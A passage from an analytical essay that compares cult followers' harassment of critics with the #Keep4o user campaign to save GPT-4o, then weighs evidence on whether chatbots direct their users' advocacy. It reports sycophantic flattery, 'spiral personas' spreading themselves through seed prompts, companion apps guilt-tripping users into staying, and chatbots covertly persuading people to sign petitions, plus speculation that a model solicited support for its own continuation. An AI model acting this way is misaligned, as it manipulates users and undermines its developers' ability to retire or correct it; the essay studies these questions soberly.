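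Even so, engaged followership describes parts of the Scientology record better than blind obedience does. The agent who befriended Cooper did not need an order to welcome the thought of her suicide. Fair Game gave members permission to harm enemies, which would matter most to people who already wanted to do so. The comparison with laboratory experiments is limited, however, because a volunteer has known the experimenter for less than an hour and can go home afterwards, while Scientologists had spent years in the church and some were afraid of it.

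### Outrage without orders

Alice Marwick, who studies online abuse, explains how a crowd can attack someone without being told to. In *The sociology of networked harassment*, Carrigan (2021) outlines the steps in Marwick's model. Somebody accuses the target of breaking a moral rule. A person or account with a larger audience repeats the accusation. Loosely connected people then attack the target with a message or two each, which together can be overwhelming even if no single message is. The attackers feel they are enforcing a rule that decent people share.

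Marwick (2021) based the model in *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* on interviews with 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine employees who handled safety at social media platforms. The interviews concern real conduct, but as described by its targets and by moderators, so the harassers' motives are largely inferred. Testing this explanatory model would require a different kind of study, perhaps of harassers themselves.

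The model fits the start of the campaign against Cuenca, since at least one pastor said he sued because of the tweet itself. It does not explain why the pastors' complaints were nearly identical. Marwick includes fandoms and political groups among the communities that harass people this way, so a crowd can do it without a leader.

### Fans who say they would break the law

Research on celebrity worship concerns devotion to someone the follower has usually never met. *The absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship* describes three levels. At the first, a person enjoys following a celebrity and talking about him with friends. At the second, she becomes preoccupied with his private life. At the third, which researchers call borderline-pathological, she is willing to do something illegal or immoral to please him.

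The best prevalence figures don't show how many people reach the third level. In *Prevalence of celebrity worship*, Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues (2024) estimated that 4.53% of Hungarian adults aged 18 to 64, and 8.51% of those under 35, had a high level of admiration for a celebrity. One of their seven questions was whether a fan would consider spending several thousand dollars on something like a napkin the celebrity had used, but none was about breaking the law.

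Two years later, in *When fandom becomes a problem*, Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 1.4% of adults were "problematic" fans. This time they asked about signs of addiction, such as failing to cut down or losing interest in everything else. Both estimates started with 2,028 Hungarians and appear to come from the same survey, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

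The 2026 paper mentions willingness to do something illegal "if the celebrity requested it" as a known feature of extreme worship. Like the question about persecution if Trump called for it, this involves a hypothetical request. Most celebrities never make one, and a fan can agree on a questionnaire without facing any consequences. The answer measures only stated willingness, and is little evidence about a fan who harasses a journalist because she thinks her idol would be pleased.

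### What followers say moved them

Members and former members of the groups in the court record have explained their actions in ways that only partly match the theories. Robert Dardano, who helped steal Cooper's psychiatric file, said he had thought Scientology would save the planet. His explanation is a clear example of the sense of duty to a cause that Haslam and Reicher describe.

Others mentioned rewards or fear. The man who said he had collected a woman's fingerprints for Scientology remembered being a hero to his superiors, and Larry Wollersheim stayed in the church partly out of fear. None of the fusion studies would detect these motives, because people can act for status or out of fear without feeling at one with anyone.

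The belief that a critic is a criminal may matter most for lawsuits. Bronfman's lawyers said she believed this of NXIVM's opponents in Mexico, and Hubbard taught it about everyone who attacked Scientology. A follower who believes this can see harassment as a kind of law enforcement, as Marwick's model would predict, and need not think of himself as cruel. The belief also protects the leader's reputation, since a criminal's accusations are easier to dismiss.

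People gave most of these accounts after leaving, often during a lawsuit against the group or after an arrest, and they may have claimed to act from duty because it sounds better than spite. Members who refused to take part have seldom been asked why. Still, the accounts suggest that the explanations apply to different people. Engaged followership fits agents who acted on orders and believed in them, while Marwick's model fits volunteers who reacted to an insult. Fusion may help explain why Bronfman remained loyal to Raniere after his conviction, although she is not known to have taken the questionnaire.

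Fusion can also fade. The original theory treated it as nearly irreversible, but Martel and colleagues found that average fusion with Trump fell after his defeat became clear, and the researchers who proposed the theory have since allowed for such changes. Dardano, who committed burglaries for Scientology, later helped a lawyer who was suing it.

### The trouble with "brainwashing"

A more popular explanation is that the group brainwashed its members, meaning that it took control of their minds and left them unable to choose. Critics object that if the only evidence that a woman was brainwashed is that she did what her leader wanted, calling her brainwashed doesn't explain why she obeyed. They also object that if every obedient member was brainwashed, nobody below the leader would be to blame for framing Cooper.

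The objection succeeds against that version of the idea, but it doesn't show that members always acted freely. The judges who called Wollersheim's participation involuntary relied on threats and captivity, which anyone could check, and the collateral that the women of DOS handed over was just as concrete. Threats and lies of this kind can reduce a person's responsibility, and a court can assess them without deciding whether anyone controlled the person's mind.

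The same test gives a different result for Bronfman. She had a fortune, her own lawyers and a family outside the group, and she wrote the emails about Rick Ross herself. Raniere may have deceived her about a great deal, but she is still responsible for those emails. Lauren Salzman is a harder case, because she was one of the women under Raniere's control in DOS and also pleaded guilty to crimes in his service, so "brainwashed" would describe her only in part.

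Identity fusion has an advantage over brainwashing as an explanation because researchers can measure it before anyone acts and then check whether their predictions were wrong. It also doesn't excuse followers' actions, since a fused person acts by her own will for a leader she regards as part of herself.

### No one has yet asked about chatbots

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured identity fusion with a chatbot, or users' willingness to fight for one. The nearest research is about closeness and dependence. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports on users who chose one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to represent themselves and their AI companion. The circles resemble the pictorial fusion scale but come from research on close relationships, and the study was about wellbeing. *The persuasive power of large language models* used a fusion measure, but the larger circle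 represented a controversial topic, not the AI.

Two questionnaires come a little closer to measuring loyalty. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked users whether their companion was irreplaceable and whether they would become restless or irritable if someone stopped them from using it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) included items on willingness to retrain an AI after an interruption or memory loss, and to buy related merchandise. A user could agree with all of these statements without ever showing even mild hostility toward the company.

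People may be able to fuse with a chatbot, since researchers have already found fusion with brands and animals. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* reports that people can even fuse with a group they don't belong to if they think others are treating it unjustly. Its participants included people hoping to fight for a Kurdish militia. Someone who believes that a company is mistreating its chatbot might feel something similar.

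Feigin and colleagues found that people fused with a country or leader were more likely than others to support violence in defence of that country or leader, but people fused with a value, such as freedom, were not. They suggest that this is partly because a value cannot feel or suffer. If so, the users most likely to defend a chatbot would be those who believe it can be hurt. *Self-Expansion Through AI* reports on a questionnaire that measured that belief as well as closeness, so a researcher would need to add only a few questions about what users would do to a journalist or official who wanted the chatbot shut down. GPT-4o users have so far shown their attachment in posts, petitions and protests.

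## Observation of AI users: the campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for 451 days it was ChatGPT's default model. It was warm, chatty and quick to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. Some users saw it as a friend or partner, and others built their work around it. People from both groups protested when OpenAI took it away. Their campaign, #Keep4o, is the best evidence so far of what users do when they lose a chatbot they are attached to.

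### Two removals

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained on Reddit, and in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) thought the loss of GPT-4o was their biggest grievance. Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints* reports that OpenAI started bringing the model back within about a day, and paying customers could soon choose it again. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

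In September users found that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this was happening. OpenAI described the switching as a safety measure. It had reason to want one, because the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company in August. Campaigners complained that they were paying for one model and getting another.

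On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners called the figure misleading because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not select the model. They put the total number of users at about 800 million. If that is right, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people a day.

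OpenAI kept to its date, so users had fifteen days' notice. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets them build other software on its models, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

### What the posts were about

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% showed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated the model as a companion. One user had named the companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". About 13% showed practical dependence, for example in a creative business, and 6.3% showed both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the study's ten codes, so attachment was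 common but most posts did not clearly express it.

Lai also examined what turned private disappointment into a demand for rights. A program searched each post for words about losing a choice and words about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and in 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85. Words of grief and friendship were not significantly linked to mentions of a lost choice.

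The most dramatic result was that 51.6% of posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", also used rights language. But that was only 16 of 31 posts, and a few busy accounts could have written several each. Among posts that complained of lost choice in milder terms, 14.6% used rights language, no higher than the rate in the remaining posts. The two measures may also overlap, since someone who says a company "forced" a change on her is already close to saying that it violated her rights. Lai claims only an association in the methods section, but calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract.

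Wu's study covers 61,846 original posts made from August 2025 to March 2026 by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. The study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, to classify the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. Posts were classified by main theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and specific claims or demands.

| Rank | Theme (% of all 57,419 posts) | Reason (% of the 22,879 posts giving one) | Claim (% of the 27,560 posts making one) |
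|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's response and trust in it: 15.3 | Trust and continuity of a relationship: 36.7 | OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility: 46.3 |
| 2 | Experiences with GPT-4o: 14.9 | Style and quality of its responses: 30.6 | Restore or keep access: 42.1 |
| 3 | Collective action: 10.9 | Users' rights: 29.2 | Stop rerouting and similar interventions: 20.8 |
| 4 | User rights and AI governance: 9.7 | No equivalent alternative: 28.2 | Let users choose: 19.8 |
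| 5 | GPT-4o's distinctive value: 9.5 | Public value and social ethics: 25.2 | Stop stigmatising users: 12.9 |
| 6 | Rerouting and other changes to the model: 7.9 | Personal support and shared history: 11.4 | Rights and welfare: 12.2 |
| 7 | Handling of the transition: 6.7 | Other: 1.6 | Fair notice and replacement: 11.6 |
| 8 | Alternatives: 2.3 | | Long-term preservation: 3.5 |
| 9 | | | Other: 1.4 |
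| 10 | | | Compensation or other redress: 1.1 |

The remaining 22.8% of posts had no clear theme. A post could have up to two reasons and three claims, so those columns add up to more than 100%.

The most common reason people gave for keeping the model was a relationship with it, and the most common demand was that OpenAI account for its decisions, but the two seldom appeared in the same post. Only 8.9% of the posts that demanded accountability also gave trust or a relationship as a reason, while 37.9% appealed to users' rights. Of the posts that asked for access to GPT-4o, 24.7% mentioned a relationship. The "rights and welfare" category would be the most useful for finding people who campaigned for the model's own sake, because it includes claims about the moral status of AI, but Wu doesn't separate these from claims about the rights of human users.

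These percentages are provisional. One person has recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody has yet checked the themes or claims in the same way. The study may also not be independent of the campaign. In May, about three months before Wu's paper, the #Keep4o Community (2026) issued a case file containing early results from what appear to be the same 61,846 posts. The 6,270 accounts are fewer than 1% of the roughly 800,000 people who may have been using GPT-4o daily, so the studies describe campaigners much better than they describe users.

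### What the campaigners did

The campaign's main petition dates from April 2025, before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. It had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Only 472 people had signed a later petition asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people could study and preserve it.

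Campaigners also pressed their case when OpenAI took questions. When its staff held a question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users left more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical, The Decoder reported. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes thousands of messages about the model arriving during a live interview with Altman. Other users posted videos of themselves crying or sent handwritten letters to San Francisco. On 28 February, two weeks after OpenAI retired the model, about thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes.

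Some of the campaign was closer to lobbying. Volunteers gathered more than 1,300 testimonials and ran a survey that eventually had 645 respondents. They prepared the survey's findings for the justice departments of California and Delaware, arguing that removing GPT-4o harmed disabled users most. In August 2025 one user wrote an open letter to OpenAI's leaders, a copy of which is on SuperX. The user, who claimed to be an executive at a firm with 65 ChatGPT accounts, threatened to send the letter to the company's investors if nobody replied soon, much as a customer might threaten to complain to head office.

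The most aggressive document is a press release that the #keep4o community (2026) put out on 10 February, three days before GPT-4o's retirement. The community demanded continued access, the model's weights and a signed public apology, and announced a mass cancellation of subscriptions for 13 February if OpenAI refused. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate the company. The number of people who cancelled is unknown.

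The release accused OpenAI's staff of mocking grieving users, named three employees and quoted their posts. One, who goes by "roon", had written in November that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", a remark that Wu also documents. Another, according to the release, had advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a beach for the day OpenAI retired the model.

The release contained no instruction to contact these employees, and quoting people's public statements is a normal part of criticism. But a press release that lists employees' account names beside accusations of "cruelty" could set off the kind of crowd attack Marwick describes, even if the people who wrote it wanted only an apology.

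### How an association became a proof

The same press release cited Lai's study against OpenAI. It said the analysis "proves" that the uprising was "mathematically predictable", and that protest rates "skyrocket" from 14.9% to 51.6% when OpenAI takes away choice. It also said that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance.

Lai's data can't show who joins the campaign, because everyone in the sample was already posting under its hashtag. The percentages describe which words appeared together, and the higher one depends on those 31 posts. Lai examined no one's brain, although according to the release, the study also established that the removal caused a "neurological" form of bereavement. Lai took the idea of technology bereavement from earlier research on people who had lost AI companions.

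The campaign treated its own survey in much the same way. It compared GPT-4o's effect on users' lives with that of antidepressants because its statistical model accounted for 8.4% to 12.1% of the variation in how respondents rated their lives. Antidepressant trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo, but this survey appears to have had no comparison group. Because it began in December 2025, respondents also had to remember how they had felt before they used GPT-4o. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs, which suggests that the survey mostly reached people who already wanted GPT-4o back.

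Advocates often overstate research. This is not harassment, but it could lead a campaigner to believe sincerely that science had proved OpenAI's guilt, just as some religious believers may have sued in good faith.

### Reports of threats to staff

Very little evidence supports the claim that users threatened OpenAI employees. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), an automated summary of a technology talk show dated 10 November, reports that staff were receiving threatening messages, many of which looked AI-generated. It attributes this claim to Rune Kvist, who worked at a different company, AIUC. The summary does not quote the messages or describe the threats.

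The summary may also name the wrong person. "Rune" sounds like "roon", an OpenAI employee who had posted his wish for the model's death only four days earlier. If the software transcribed the name wrongly, the report could have come from roon describing his own inbox, which would make it considerably more credible, but this is a guess. The summary is also unreliable because it refers to a decision to retire GPT-4o at a time when paying users could still select the model and OpenAI had not announced a date for removing it from ChatGPT.

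No OpenAI employee seems to have published an account of being threatened. The Reddit posts quoted in *ChatGPT GPT-4o users are raging at OpenAI on Reddit right now* (2026) express anger and grief but contain no threats. In an August 2025 post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), roon said that some interactions with GPT-4o scared him, but he was talking about strange things happening between users and the model.

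The threats are unconfirmed. By the standard of proof applied to Scientology and NXIVM, the evidence for them is weaker than a civil complaint, in which a named person makes specific accusations and can be held to them. The threats are not implausible, because roon had insulted something that thousands of people loved, and employees who receive threats may have good reasons not to disclose them.

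Neither study of the posts can settle the matter. Wu left out replies, where abuse of a particular person would be most likely to appear, and had no category for threats. Lai included replies but stopped collecting data in mid-August, nearly three months before the reported messages. Neither study had access to private messages.

### Researchers, journalists and bereaved families

GPT-4o also had critics outside OpenAI, the most serious of whom were the families who sued. After the Raines' case, seven more suits in November 2025 alleged that the model emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* is typical of the unfriendly press coverage and discusses the campaign alongside those suits.

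One accusation of harassing a bereaved family is on record, against OpenAI. Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025) reports that the company asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial service, along with photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". A defendant in a wrongful-death case may look for witnesses who knew the person who died, but it is hard to see why it would need the eulogies. No comparable report of users attacking the family has surfaced.

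There is less evidence about how the campaigners treated journalists and researchers. In the February press release, they accused the media of treating grief as mental illness, and 12.9% of the posts that made claims in Wu's study objected to this kind of stigma. These objections are argument, not harassment, and some were fair. The campaigners praised Lai in the release, but Lai had written sympathetically about them. A better test would be how they treated a researcher who concluded that GPT-4o had harmed people, which neither study examined.

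Neither the press release nor the May case file mentions a user suing a critic, though both describe the campaign's actions at length. Lai and Wu don't report such a lawsuit either. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a small claim in a local court could easily go unnoticed, but it is fairly good evidence that the campaign did not adopt lawsuits against critics as a tactic.

### Ordinary consumer protest?

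The campaign can be read as customers complaining that a company took away something they had paid for, and they had better grounds than most. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice but gave fifteen days. It had switched people who had chosen GPT-4o to other models, and at least one employee said publicly that he hoped the model would die. OpenAI had also encouraged the kind of bond that it later treated as a risk. When the company launched GPT-4o, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

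Many complaints were about work or consumer rights rather than love for the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that some users mainly minded the damage to their work, and campaigners on the Keep4o website appeal to paying customers' right to know and right to choose. The May case file proposed that users pay OpenAI for an extra GPT-4o subscription with a daily usage limit. Lai compares the protest with earlier ones against Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Users are now petitioning in much the same terms to save an old ChatGPT voice feature, which OpenAI plans to retire on 11 December (*Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026)).

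The campaigners' behaviour after they lost also supports this reading. QbitAI observes that they asked for less and less. People determined to punish an enemy might have become more extreme once petitions had failed. At first the campaigners wanted GPT-4o back. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

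The consumer interpretation of the campaign correctly describes what people did. Petitions, cancellations and letters to regulators are lawful. Apart from the unconfirmed threats, nothing in the record resembles what Scientologists did to Paulette Cooper or what Clare Bronfman paid for.

It explains their motives less convincingly. Customers seldom hold vigils for discontinued software or write to it, as one user did to GPT-4o, "Rest in latent space, my love." Trust or a continuing relationship was the leading reason in Wu's data, and very few posts were mainly about finding a substitute. Attachment probably explains why people were still campaigning eight months after the retirement, when someone who had only lost a useful tool would long since have found another. But people with a lasting attachment can still protest lawfully, as these users have so far.

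Campaigners may have focused on OpenAI partly because only the company could restore GPT-4o, and they had little to gain from going after a journalist. A critic whose evidence persuaded a regulator to shut down a model would be more exposed, and #Keep4o doesn't show how users would treat that critic. The two studies could also have missed a single determined and wealthy user like Bronfman.

### Replika users in 2023

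Users had mourned a changed chatbot before. In 2023 the company behind the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. According to research that Lai reviews, many users experienced this as the death of their companion. They felt betrayed as well as bereaved, and treated the update as a moral wrong. The #Keep4o campaign had the same mixture of grief and accusation, although OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant and most people never used it for romance.

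People who lose a companion do not always fight the company. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Lai found few such stories among the GPT-4o protesters, and suggests they believed their companion existed only in that model, so pressuring OpenAI was their only option. By February 2026, though, some were building their own versions. The Replika research that Lai describes does not mention attacks on the app's critics, but it studied grief, and people asked about loss may not mention messages they sent to journalists.

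## Evidence on whether a chatbot directs its users' advocacy

The #Keep4o campaigners petitioned and lobbied for GPT-4o, and some probably used it to do the writing. A leader can want his followers to defend him and tell them to do it. Keith Raniere's emails to Clare Bronfman prove that he drafted the threatening letters to women who had been in DOS. The equivalent evidence for a chatbot would be a chat log in which the model proposed a campaign on its own behalf before the user had thought of one. Few such logs are public, so most of the argument rests on what users posted afterwards.

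### Spiral personas

The most complete argument that chatbots steer their users is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. Lopez set out to study people who became psychotic after long conversations with chatbots. She manually looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and concluded that psychosis was only a small part of what was going on. Many users thought they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot and had begun posting on its behalf. She called these characters spiral personas because their messages were so often about spirals, recursion and awakening.

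Lopez describes a typical case as a series of stages in 2025:

- **April:** A user reports that ChatGPT, nearly always running GPT-4o, has woken up.
- **May:** The user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto about its consciousness. The two now call themselves a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests disappear from the account.
- **June:** They start a project together.
- **July:** The chatbot writes almost everything the account posts, including long exchanges with other people's personas.
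- **August:** The whole trend cools, probably because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o for the first time. Some users had broken away in earlier months, most often after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie.

She says that the timing varied a great deal and that she put the stages in this order partly to tell the story.

In these projects, users spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5 and about half worked. Users also made "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to revive it later or on another company's model. They founded forums and websites and published manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models. Some campaigned for AI rights, which troubled Lopez least because the campaigning was mostly honest and usually matched something the user already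 believed.

She compares the harmful cases to parasitism and notes that a parasite need not intend anything. She thinks the behaviour most likely arose without a plan, but she leaves open the possibility that some models use people deliberately, and mentions the campaign that brought GPT-4o back in August 2025. At first she thought the model had been lucky, but she later became less sure and warned that future models would know the tactic works. She offers no evidence that GPT-4o started or steered the campaign.

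### What the Reddit posts leave out

Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the real number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even 20,000 cases would be about one in 10,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she cites. Nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and posted nothing. She names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as risk factors, but she studied only people who fitted the pattern, so she couldn't compare them with users who didn't.

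She also gives no figures for how many people read the posts. Moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts quickly, which is one reason the users founded their own forums. Much of the audience on those forums was presumably other dyads. A persona that gets its user to write to fellow believers has less influence than one might infer from the number of posts.

It is also hard to tell belief from play. A manifesto signed jointly by a person and a chatbot could be a sincere declaration or collaborative fiction, and people often enjoy staying in character. Some commenters on the essay noticed that the personas' language resembled internet horror stories, which language models have certainly been trained on. Lopez wondered whether to call the documents about replacing human civilisation live-action role-play, and found them "very silly".

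A commenter called nostalgebraist made nearly the opposite objection, that Lopez paid too little attention to what users believed. He argued that someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble will naturally post strange texts if they might help. He called this misguided altruism, and compared the essay to an account of Christianity that describes how people copy the Bible without mentioning that they think it is true. Lopez answered that users acted partly from altruism and partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, and that the AI had planted this self-importance. Another commenter thought the AI had more likely encouraged self-importance that was already there.

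If nostalgebraist is right, these users resemble Robert Dardano, who burgled a psychiatrist's office because he thought Scientology would save the planet. But Dardano's superiors chose his targets, while a user who concludes from a chatbot's poetry that it is suffering may have done so alone.

Sycophancy is a simpler explanation for much of this. A model that agrees with whatever a user hints at will agree that it is conscious, and then that it deserves rights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A model like that could inflame a user's grievance against anyone, including its own maker, without any aim of its own. Lopez also found personas that opposed spiral beliefs, and thought these personas were just mirroring their users, as a sycophantic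 model would.

That update can't have started the trend, though. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, but Lopez saw the cases multiply from the beginning of April. She suspects an update released on 27 March.

Her best argument against sycophancy is that people with very different interests ended up with the same spirals. Some were upset to find that others had "stolen" the insights they had reached with their chatbot. If the chatbots had only reflected their users, the results should have varied more, so the similarity does suggest that much of the content came from the model. But it isn't evidence that the spirals had a common purpose, because nearly all of these people were talking to the same model, and a quirk of its training or seed prompts passed between users would have the same effect.

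The missing conversations would help settle whether chatbots direct their users' advocacy. Lopez found only a few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a seed. One commenter, who said chatbots had put him in a trance-like state for about three months, described how he made a spore. He had been copying transcripts from one model to another, and asked the AI to condense its personality into a "sigil" because a full transcript took up too much space. A stranger who found the sigil online might have thought a persona was trying to reproduce itself.

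### Three ways a plea gets written

In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to keep a version of GPT-4o that it planned to withdraw. Someone replied that the plea contained false statements typical of poor AI models, and that developers could still choose from three other versions of GPT-4o. The person who replied may have been wrong to suggest that an AI wrote the plea. Even if GPT-4o did draft it, the user could have come to post it in at least three ways.

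A chatbot may have prompted a user's advocacy. For example, a user getting help with some code mentions that OpenAI is about to withdraw the version they are using. Without being asked, the chatbot replies that developers should object publicly, and it supplies a post.

Alternatively, the user may have asked for the message. If he types "Write something to persuade OpenAI to keep this model," the model will write it, just as it would write an appeal to save a bus route. In that case, he is campaigning on his own initiative and using the model as a writing tool.

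The habit may instead have spread by copying. A user sees a plea that has attracted sympathy, pastes it into ChatGPT and asks for one like it, and other people then copy the new plea. After many rounds, the pleas in circulation would be the ones that best move readers to copy them, even if neither the model nor any user intended that. John David Pressman, another commenter on Lopez's essay, said he had described this process in November 2022. He thought that people who post AI text online might, by choosing what to share, favour personas that encourage more sharing.

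The finished plea could be identical in all three cases. A reader could learn what had happened only from the conversation that produced it, and even that could mislead. Some chatbots end many of their replies by offering to do something more, so a model might suggest a letter of complaint after hearing about any disappointment, whether the letter would go to OpenAI or to a landlord.

The explanations can also overlap. A user may ask for a short note and receive a passionate plea to keep the model running, with much of the emotion supplied by the model. Whether the words came from the user or the model may hardly matter to a critic who receives them, but it matters a good deal for prevention, because a company can retrain a model that solicits support but has no similar control over its users.

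### Messages to an OpenAI employee

In August 2025 "roon", the OpenAI employee who later said he hoped GPT-4o would die, wrote that he had received "quite a few" private messages asking for its return, and that many were "clearly written by 4o". Another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written them. Kellogg reproduces both posts.

Neither of them published any of the messages. Roon worked at OpenAI and presumably knew the model's style well, so his impression deserves some weight. But people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day may start to write like it, which may be what the reply meant. Even if GPT-4o did write the messages, that would show only who drafted them. A user who felt he had lost a friend in GPT-4o might well have chosen to send messages in its voice.

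Many of the users in Lopez's cases let GPT-4o write nearly all their posts, which is a reason to take roon seriously. But nothing in the cases suggests that GPT-4o told anyone to write to him.

### The instruction to reassure users

In a February 2026 press release, the #keep4o community accused OpenAI of using GPT-4o against its campaign. It said that new instructions required "Forced Positivity" and that the model had to present the move to a newer one as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If this is true, GPT-4o's answers worked against the effort to save it.

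The claim appears to go back to a screenshot that a Reddit user posted and said came from a credible source. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day* reproduces the text. According to the text, some users may feel anxious, angry or distressed about losing GPT-4o, and the model must answer calmly and supportively if they bring up its retirement. The part about a positive transition applies only when a user "specifically asks about the experience of using a non-4o model". The campaigners left out that condition, which made a limited instruction look like a general one.

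OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that the text is real. One Reddit user similarly reported that ChatGPT repeatedly wrote "it's not over", but a chatbot might write that to any grieving person. OpenAI's help page *What to expect when models change* is at least consistent with the screenshot. It tells users that losing a familiar model can be frustrating or disappointing, and that OpenAI trains its models to encourage real-world connection.

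If the instruction was genuine, it would have been defensible, since some of these users were in distress and a model that expressed grief over its own retirement could have made them worse. Telling the model to guide people towards "satisfaction" with another product is harder to defend. Either way, the instruction would mean that the company had tried to use the chatbot to steer its users away from advocacy. It also makes a model's own wishes harder to identify, because a company could just as easily instruct a model to ask for support.

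### Companions that plead with users to stay

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers control the conversation. The best-studied case of a chatbot asking for something for itself is when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user of six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers read the companions' replies.

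On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as inducing guilt, hinting at something left unsaid, or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a mental wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

Pleading is common, but the test doesn't show where it came from. A company may have instructed its characters to plead, or the underlying model may have learned to do so from fiction. On some apps, users create the characters and may have made them needy. Flourish's chatbot never pleaded in the test, which suggests that a company can prevent pleading if it wants to.

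De Freitas and colleagues then measured how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person then received one of six scripted replies. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

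The most direct appeal to guilt, in which the companion said it existed solely for the user and begged them not to leave, was much weaker. It kept people in the chat for 42 seconds and 0.93 messages. Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or irritation, and showed no sign that guilt or enjoyment played a part. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person had replied. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were going, as in "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

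This is measured behaviour, but chatting for an extra minute is very different from joining a campaign. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A chatbot that begged strangers to defend it might therefore turn some of them into critics. People who have talked to a companion every day for a year could react quite differently. De Freitas and colleagues did not test such users, but they note that guilt usually depends on an established relationship.

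### Chatbots that persuade people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot can get people to do something outside the conversation. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults each talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most participants, the researchers had told the model to win support for a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The other participants discussed something neutral. To count as a signatory, a person had to enter a name and email address on a separate website and submit the form.

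In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points. People also gave the group behind the petition a larger share of their bonus payment, by 4.9 percentage points. In a test of effort, people clicked a button slightly more often to raise money for the group, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

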